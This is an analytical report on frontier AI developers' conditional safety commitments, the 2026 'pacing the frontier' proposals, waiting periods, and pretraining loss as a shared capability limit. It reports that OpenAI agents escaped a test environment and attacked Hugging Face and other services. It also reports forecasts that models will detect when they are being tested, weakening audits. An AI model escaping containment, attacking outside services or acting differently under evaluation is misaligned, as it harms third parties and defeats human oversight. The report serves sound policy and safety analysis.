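OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and the press reported it at once (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

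The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because if the rival has no filter against biological misuse, almost any filter is more protective. The condition on overall risk is the main restraint, and it could be a serious one, because a second unguarded model might reach many people who would never have found the first, especially if the second is easier to use. But OpenAI makes that assessment itself, while a competitor is winning its customers.

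Google DeepMind's statement is broader and vaguer. Its framework presents the safeguards that depend on wide adoption as recommendations for the whole industry. The February 2025 version added that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not name those organisations or specify how many would be enough, so a rival could not tell what it would have to do to make Google's promise firm.

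The 2025 clause lets OpenAI relax its own safety requirements if a rival is careless, but in its 2018 Charter OpenAI promised to give way to a careful rival. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

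On paper, this is the most generous promise a frontier developer has made to a competitor, since it would end a race instead of regulating it. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and would itself judge whether the other project shared its values and was close enough to success. Two laboratories that distrust each other could both make such a promise and both carry on, each sure that the other didn't qualify. The promise also doesn't cover thresholds reached before AGI, such as a model that can help make a pathogen today.

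### How Anthropic's exception became its policy

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The first version, in September 2023, made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024 the exception was much wider. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

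The February 2026 rewrite built this concern into the whole policy by separating Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. GovAI points out that some of these recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy. Anthropic still promises to "strive to advance" them, but no longer promises to meet them alone.

Anthropic's recommendations for automated research differ widely from its own plans. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that no attacker, even one backed by the most powerful states, and no malicious insider, even the chief executive, could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, test how its models behave, and publish reports that outsiders review. These measures are substantial, but the company says it can't by itself guarantee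 the safety of AI this advanced.

Anthropic made the change partly because its test results were ambiguous, the strictest safeguards might be beyond any single company, and governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It could have kept the old structure and defined the strictest safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. In the new text, Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It wrote that this had not yet happened.

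The company describes its old policy as a promise made "without regard to" what other developers did. That slightly overstates the promise, because the company added an exception in 2024. Few readers would have noticed this condition before the rewritten policy made it visible.

Sceptics can also find some support in the policy's revision log. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between its regular tests to six months, after finishing its latest round three days late under the old rule. In the same update it downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a "checkpoint" for further testing. In May 2025, the month it switched on its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasonable explanations for each change. For instance, stopping a few employees from stealing a model does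 little if the main danger is thousands of users getting round a filter. Other changes tightened the policy. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, has been able to demand an outside review of its risk reports. Even so, a rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's commitments would notice how easily the company can revise them.

### Do these clauses weaken the promise or make it honest?

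The case against the clauses is that they loosen a threshold when a competitor is about to win, which is when it needs to hold. Any developer will keep a safeguard that doesn't put it at a disadvantage. The company that benefits from loosening the threshold also decides whether its rival has been careless. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related complaint that the framework is so vague about the level of assurance required that it "isn't much of a commitment" even before any rival misbehaves.

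The clauses can also interact badly. For example, one developer might release a dangerous model with no safeguards. A second might then relax its own safeguards while staying slightly more protective than the first, as its policy allows. A third might then find that neither competitor has comparable safeguards and relax its own too. All three would have followed their policies, but the least careful developer would have led the other two to weaken their safeguards.

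On the other hand, a company that promises to stop regardless of what rivals do may not keep that promise under pressure, and if it wouldn't, the public is better off knowing beforehand. A developer that pauses alone also loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Some of the new rules make it harder to back away from a threshold. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that others already impose, its board and its trust must both approve, and it must publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. OpenAI's clause also requires a public admission.

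Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different kinds of clause. OpenAI's and Google's clauses let each company do less when others behave badly, but don't oblige it to do more if a competitor adopts excellent safeguards.

In an appendix to its current policy, Anthropic makes safety promises that depend on its competitors. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay development and release until it can. It makes a similar promise if it is clearly ahead and no competitor is close behind. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not a delay.

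The first of these is close to a conditional commitment, and it is the most useful clause in any of the seven policies for building a shared threshold. But its conditions are very hard to meet. "Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated research, so the promise does not apply to a model that is dangerous only in biology. All the relevant competitors must be careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic must also have strong evidence, which it expects it will often lack.

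If four developers reached automated research within a few months of one another, and only three of them were careful, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would bind it. The promise for a leader wouldn't apply because Anthropic wouldn't be clearly ahead, and the promise to match careful competitors wouldn't apply because the fourth developer would have no convincing argument for safety. This may be the most likely version of the race. Anthropic would still have its own plan, and it says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but no other developer could count on it to pause.

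Evidence about competitors would make the appendix bind more often, and the companies could supply it to each other. Anthropic's recommended security for automated research depends on the strongest attackers outside a "credible industry-wide safety regime", so developers inside such a regime would also benefit by not having to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

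## What have the leading developers offered each other since September 2026?

Anthropic has promised to match careful rivals, but only when it has evidence that they are careful. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed getting such evidence from outside evaluators working inside every frontier developer. He also asked the industry to slow down together. Over the next eleven weeks Anthropic and OpenAI made several more offers. These differ in who has to act first, and some are requests to lawmakers rather than offers.

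| Date (2026) | Offer | Who is bound so far | Kind of offer | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic, and OpenAI by its promise to match | Unilateral | Loss of privacy, but no delay |
| 12 September | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress in democratic countries | Nobody | Conditional on rivals and on government help | Slower progress, by an unstated amount |
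| September | Safety collaboration | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Mutual and voluntary | Staff time and shared knowledge |
| 30 November | Five principles for legislation | Nobody until a law passes | Call for law | Tests, inspections and a 60 to 90 day wait |
| 30 November | 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic | Unilateral, as an experiment | Two weeks of weaker AI help per model |
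| 30 November | Later start for the next pretraining run | Anthropic | Unilateral, once | At least six weeks |
| 30 November | Limits on how far AI may exceed people | Nobody until developers agree on a limit | Conditional on rivals | Nothing yet |

### Amodei's reasons and his three steps

Amodei came late to the idea of slowing down. Puel's *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he thought it essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic's position was that it did not need to slow down.

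Less than a month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become so useful for building their successors. The second was that in July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services (also covered in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet. He asked every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

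He also said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one, because researchers would have learned little from extra time with the models of that time, which couldn't deceive people or act on their own to any serious degree. Today's models show many of the faults that safety researchers want to study. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on safety.

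His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check that it follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
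- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did, and Amodei wanted governments to require the same of everyone else. The second step needs the whole industry, and he expected parts of it to need government support for legal reasons. The third step is beyond any company's control. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he ranked the possible deals by difficulty: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then testing before release, and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

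On 12 September Anthropic promised to let outsiders monitor it, but did not promise to train or release anything more slowly. The monitoring still helps its rivals, because a promise to slow down is hard to rely on when nobody can see whether the company is keeping it. But Amodei wanted developers to take on the harder part of the plan, limiting progress, together.

The phrase "pacing the frontier" came from employees of frontier AI companies. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei adopted their diagnosis and added one step that a company could take on its own.

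### Nine hours of replies

The heads of three rival companies answered the same day. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington, and Elon Musk replied about an hour later, Sam Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Although they are competitors, Musk wrote that "Dario is right." But he committed himself to almost nothing, and didn't mention evaluators, limits or any change at xAI.

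Altman's reply was the most useful of the three. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier, called the commitment to evaluators "a great idea" and added that "we will do the same" (reproduced in Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). OpenAI had matched the one unilateral part of the plan within hours, but the reply did not take up Amodei's second and third steps. Over the following days, Altman went further and backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, while insisting that pacing does not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he also accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost. In an interview released on the day of the essay, he had already ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI in 2026 because the company had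 too much safety work to do.

Hassabis was the most careful. He said the essay "points towards the right path forward" but "the details need working through", and he did not commit to any of them, including the evaluators.

According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against a slowdown two days before the essay came out. Huang signed the White House Accord later that month and Microsoft did not, which is one more reason to doubt that we can learn much about who would slow down from who signed the Accord.

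David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that night to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. His challenge is a fair test whether or not the accusation is true, because a company that believes what Amodei wrote should be willing to make at least some sacrifice before the law requires it.

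### The collaboration between three developers

Some cooperation had apparently begun before the essay. In mid-September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Kitson (2026) relays this from Bloomberg in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. The claim rests on Lehane's word, and he had an obvious interest in making OpenAI look cooperative then.

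Lehane compared the arrangement to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. An airline that finds a fault in a common type of aircraft can warn the others; it loses little by doing so and may save their passengers. An AI developer that learns how one of its agents got out of a test can warn its rivals in the same way. But a warning doesn't oblige an airline to ground a plane or a developer to hold back a model, and nothing in Kitson's account suggests that the three companies promised to hold models back.

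Lehane also thought collective safety mattered more than first obtaining an exemption from competition law, and Altman took the same view. Amodei had been more cautious about the legal position. The standards body that the three companies were planning that month would give this informal work rules and members.

The developers have been slower to agree on actual limits. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman has taken OpenAI's employees through three proposals the industry has discussed. The article predicted that the company would find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on a method. Anthropic and OpenAI made the next public offers on 30 November, publishing competing proposals within hours of each other.

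### Five principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for US legislation on frontier AI, which he called an early outline. Under them:

- a developer would assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents;
- government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models;
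- every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators;
- a speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding;
- developers could not go on training or deploying a model past certain capability thresholds without matching safety and security.

The fifth principle comes closest to a shared threshold. A law would set the same thresholds for every company it covered, so OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer give different answers about the same model. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could also block a release, or even a training run, through a process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

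Amodei wants a law because a single developer that drops its safeguards can endanger the public even if all the others are careful, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a long Chinese report on both companies' proposals. He would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies that complied could still be sued for harm they caused through carelessness, according to passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

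A company gives up very little by calling for a law until the law passes, and the law then restricts its rivals too. Such a call is therefore weaker evidence of willingness to accept shared thresholds than a unilateral delay. But these five principles would bind Anthropic as tightly as its rivals, and Amodei did not ask for protection from lawsuits in return, as he might have if Anthropic mainly wanted legal shelter.

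The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the first three principles but has doubts about the fifth. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Under thresholds, somebody must decide whether a company's safeguards are good enough, and Lifland expects such decisions to be contested while the science of assessing risk is as poor as it is now. He still thinks the government should have the power to block a model, because the alternative is to trust each company to weigh risks to the public against its own gains.

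### The waiting period

The speed limit is the most concrete of Amodei's proposals. A developer that finishes a model significantly more capable than its predecessors would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen considerably.

Suppose a company finishes such a model on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule, its researchers could not use the model to design better training methods until 30 April. They could immediately use it for work aimed directly at safety, such as cyber defence or finding faults in other models, and could continue capabilities research with the previous model. For two months, the company would give up whatever extra help the new model could provide with capabilities research. That is very little if the two models are nearly equal, but it could be a lot if the new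 model is a far better researcher, which is also when the wait matters most for safety.

Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version on itself, "as an experiment". Amodei acknowledged that this is much shorter than he wants in law, but argued that it breaks the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts work on its successor. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, finds this persuasive. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it pitiful, and compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

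Two sets of estimates indicate how much the wait would delay AI progress. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait, if developers kept it up throughout the acceleration, would postpone AI that matches the best human AI researchers by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each successive model, but it is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

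These figures agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress accelerates, so any error in it would affect both. They also fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. But they cover only the wait, and a capability threshold that actually stopped an AI model could add much more time.

Anthropic's delay starts when training ends, but developers save many versions of a model along the way, and an unfinished one may already be better than anything the company had before. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier. Nearly three weeks earlier, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) had proposed a stricter rule for each saved version. The developer would file a fingerprint of the version's exact weights with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days staff could use that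 version only for safety testing. A rival could check compliance more easily, since the auditor would know when the delay started. The rule would also be more disruptive, because it would stop ordinary internal uses as well as capabilities research.

### Six weeks' delay, or three days'?

Anthropic's other offer was to delay the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The start moved from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

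In the AI Futures Project's model, this six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues. Its staff can keep finding better methods during those weeks and use them in the run, so the resulting model may be late but also better than it would have been.

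Two or three days would give the world little extra time, but Anthropic's stated purpose is only to finish certain safety work before the run begins. InfoQ describes that work. Over the past few months the company has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment (making models behave as intended), security, monitoring and safeguards, and it plans to move more than 100 others. It is cleaning up the data and training environments for the next model. Any important new training method must pass a safety review before Anthropic uses it, and the most sensitive models must run on heavily restricted clusters of computers, where their weights are harder to steal. Six extra weeks of this work could make the next model safer even if it hardly changes the date of the one after.

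The same report describes two other measures that probably hurt Anthropic more in the short run than the wait. Anthropic has held back the public release of some new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, because tests showed the existing ones were not good enough for stronger models. It has also restricted internal use of one frontier model while it continues testing. Delaying a release means losing sales, and staff work more slowly without the best model.

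Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence, since traders may have been reacting to something else or may have liked the prospect of rules for everyone, but it gives no sign that they expected the delay to hurt the company much. The result on Sacks's test is mixed. Anthropic did act before any law required it to, at some disadvantage to itself, but on the best available estimate the pretraining delay changes the arrival of dangerous AI by less than a week.

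### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, published under the names of Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company. The paper presents limits on superintelligence as part of the same belief that justifies building AI, that AI should increase people's power over their own lives. Its two principles are meant for the whole industry.

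The first principle is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it vastly exceeded human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Under the second principle, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*, developers would have to show that they have "sufficient safeguards" before going past each of a series of capability thresholds.

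The second principle is a shared threshold, much like the if-then commitments that companies have written for themselves, but applied to everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for industry-wide limits the week before (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until their monitoring and security had reached specific milestones. For instance, they might first need a better way to monitor a model than reading its written reasoning. Altman and Brockman likewise want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and they suggest basing a common measure on pretraining loss.

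This offer is conditional, though rather open. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future, a commitment that "every frontier lab should be willing to make". But Constantin points out that the proposal names no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rules. Until there is a limit, OpenAI can't be asked to stop at it. Downes concludes that the proposal is a fancy way of having no limits.

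That judgment is fair to OpenAI's text but too harsh on its conduct, because the company has given up more through its unilateral actions than through its offer to the industry. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". The company had already paused for two weeks in the summer. It later delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet safety requirements, according to InfoQ. A footnote to Amodei's second essay also credits OpenAI with starting to assess the risks of internal training and use in the summer, before he proposed that every developer should have to.

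Reece contrasts the two proposals of 30 November. Amodei is mainly concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than people it becomes. Amodei's waiting period alone would delay a developer but not limit the capability it could eventually reach. If a developer kept only to OpenAI's ceiling, it could advance to that level as fast as it liked, and might get there before anyone had worked out how to monitor AI that capable.

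Amodei's fifth principle overlaps with OpenAI's second. Both companies now publicly accept that developers should not pass certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards, and that the rule should apply to their competitors too. They disagree about how to achieve this. Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint can be enough and wants the government to be able to block a model. OpenAI addresses its immediate proposal to other developers, though Altman and Brockman also think society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

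### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have done

The best-documented steps by the other three companies are joint ones. Google DeepMind is part of the safety collaboration and the plan for a standards body. The plan goes further than Hassabis's reply to Amodei because the body would open Google's work to auditors, but the body doesn't exist yet.

Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord two and a half weeks after the first essay. Amodei regards the Accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The steps are similar, but only loosely. Under the December deadlines, each signatory must hire an external auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor's access will depend on the contract. The auditor could in principle get an office, a badge and a company laptop, as Amodei's evaluators would, or just a folder of documents and a few meetings. The chief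 executives who promised employee-like access are those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Meta's contribution is hard to assess. If Zuckerberg did draft the Accord, he did more than Musk to bring the companies together, but the Accord contains no request that anyone delay a model. xAI's contribution consists of Musk's three-word reply and his signature on the Accord. Both are minor compared with OpenAI's decision to pause training of its best models.

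Google may be the easiest of the three to persuade, because its safety framework already ties some of its safeguards to what other organisations do. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun taking steps that could meet that condition, such as admitting evaluators and holding back models that aren't ready, but Google's wording is too vague to tell whether these are enough.

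## Can competing developers agree on one measure and one limit?

The industry-wide limits OpenAI has called for require something that every developer can measure. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before any later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that rivals should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's figures as a first step. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

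The "common limits" he proposed would be based on perplexity, another way of expressing loss, "and other measurements". Lower loss means a more capable model, so a limit on loss would be a minimum. Developers would stay above it until they reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors (which check a model's written reasoning). They would then set another limit and milestone.

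Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the whole passage, in which Pachocki also forecasts "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He doesn't know what these capabilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's methods of auditing alignment to work less well by then, because models will be better at noticing when someone is testing or training them. He wants developers to have shared norms by the time such models are first used, both for evaluating them and for attacking the arguments that they are safe.

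Pachocki gave no number for the limit itself, and the 0.68 to 0.7 window is not that limit. Three OpenAI employees told critics that the company wasn't making a specific proposal yet.

### What the number means

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain the calculation. You give the model the first three words, look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. You do the same for every token in the test text and average the results:

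log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "chocolate" a 50 percent chance, that token would add 0.69 to the sum, compared with 2.30 if the model gave it 10 percent.

*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports that on OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent unnamed model about 0.76. Converted to probabilities, these scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a 37 percent chance, GPT-4 40 percent and the unnamed model 47 percent. Pachocki's window is at about 50 percent, but that figure has no special significance, because the percentage depends on the test text and on how the model splits it up.

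The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a score of around 0.76, even though these improvements look small. The test text is internal OpenAI code that the company keeps out of training. Understanding what an unfamiliar program does helps a model predict its next line, which is one reason a prediction score might track something like general intelligence.

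A model's score doesn't indicate which abilities it has. A model at 0.70 might or might not be able to coach a novice through making a pathogen, so a limit on loss could supplement the thresholds for particular dangers but not replace them. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this problem among four challenges that Pachocki named in his post. The others are comparing companies, accounting for advances outside pretraining, and an unknown floor on loss.

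Loss has a floor because even a perfect model cannot predict some text. Lowering the loss on OpenAI's test from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23 percent of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.50, but 55 percent if it were 0.65. Nobody knows which floor is closer to the truth, so it is hard to judge how large an improvement any proposed limit would allow.

### How soon would a limit matter?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of the 13 models that OpenAI published, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

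At the newer rate, a developer whose best model scored 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months and 0.68 in about six. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would take nearly three years. A promise to stop somewhere in the window would therefore have had little effect on a company's plans when the window was years away, but could now affect its next big model.

The forecast depends on the second line, which covers less than a year. Broader measures of capability show no matching break, which is one cause for concern. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis, from a note of 5 December, that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its usual reports.

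The break may also have a more mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of research all at once. The steep line would then show OpenAI catching up, and the pace might not last. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation. Loss might also fall more slowly at Anthropic or Google, which may not have had the same trouble.

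The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

### The same text in different pieces

Companies use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, so equally good models can score differently on loss per token. Two companies' models might predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 150. If the first company's tokeniser splits the text into 250 tokens, its model scores 150 ÷ 250 = 0.60. If the second's splits it into 200, its model scores 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75. Under a rule that developers must stop once their score fell below 0.70, the first company would have to stop and the second could continue.

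The solution is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, b, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser:

loss per byte = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / b

Both models then score 150 ÷ 1,000 = 0.15. Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.7 would need converting too, because it is a range per token.

Anthropic would be the company with 250 tokens. Davidmanheim points out that it uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple per-token limit would make its models look significantly closer to exceeding it. OpenAI's staff replied, correctly, that adjusting for this difference wasn't hard. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint is that a company acting in good faith wouldn't leave its rival to explain why a common rule needs changing to be fair.

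The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. The company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase relays a concern that the published scores don't correct for this. If the newer tokeniser splits code into fewer pieces, the curve would understate how much the later models improved.

Counting bytes doesn't help if the companies test on different text. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code, and one company's code may be more repetitive and easier to predict. For this reason, only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Even slopes need some care, because if both models in the example reduced their total loss by 10 percent, one score would fall by 0.06 and the other by 0.075.

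A common test text would be better, but OpenAI is unlikely to give Anthropic its private code, and models may already have seen anything public. Text newer than the models' training data avoids both problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured 19 open-weight models on such text, including code and web pages, and adjusted for their tokenisers. The choice of text made little difference to the main result. Somebody could do the same for OpenAI and Anthropic, but would need their base models, before post-training, which the companies don't normally let outsiders use. Evaluators embedded at each company could run the test there.

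### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on 4 December and published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and wrote that he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures".

He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. That would help with a limit, since a company that expects its next training run to exceed the limit can plan a smaller one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has also remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete. Loss is also a better basis for a limit than computing power, because it reflects better training methods as well as larger training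 runs. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this last point in a personal comment, but doubted that loss was exactly the right measure for pacing.

Kaplan objects to basing a limit on pretraining loss. The most obvious objection is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. This stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and it can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

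To show this, Kaplan compares loss with a measure of overall capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic's own index, the AECI, gives similar scores. The losses and AECI scores below come from Kaplan's article, as reported by oaoage, and the last column comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

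| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI (Anthropic) | ECI (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (first version) | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in capability despite having almost the same loss, scoring 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI.

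The measures disagree on trends over time as well as on a few individual models. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast as before, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss barely moved in those years, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A shared limit on loss would not have restrained that acceleration. In 2026, loss suddenly fell faster, but the broader indexes showed no similar change.

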